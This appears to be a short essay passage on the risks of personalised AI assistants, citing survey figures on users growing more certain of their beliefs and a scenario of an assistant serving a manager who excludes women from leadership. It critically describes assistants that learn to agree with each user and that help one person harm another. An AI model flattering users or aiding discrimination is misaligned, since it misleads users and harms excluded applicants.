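Personalised assistants could give each person the political slant they already favour. In the Global Dialogues, 44.5% of people said that interacting with AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, while 4.8% said it had made them less certain. These figures are self-reported, and greater certainty is sometimes justified. But an assistant that learned to agree with each user could make it harder for people with different politics to agree even on the facts.

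Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a government that adopts one AI system for a whole country, and warn that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.

Personalisation fails most clearly when the user's wishes harm someone else. An assistant that adapted perfectly to a manager who didn't want women in leadership jobs would help keep them out, and a female applicant could not protect herself by changing the settings on her own assistant. A company can let people choose the length and tone of their answers, but it needs rules that apply to every user for what an assistant may help one person do to another.
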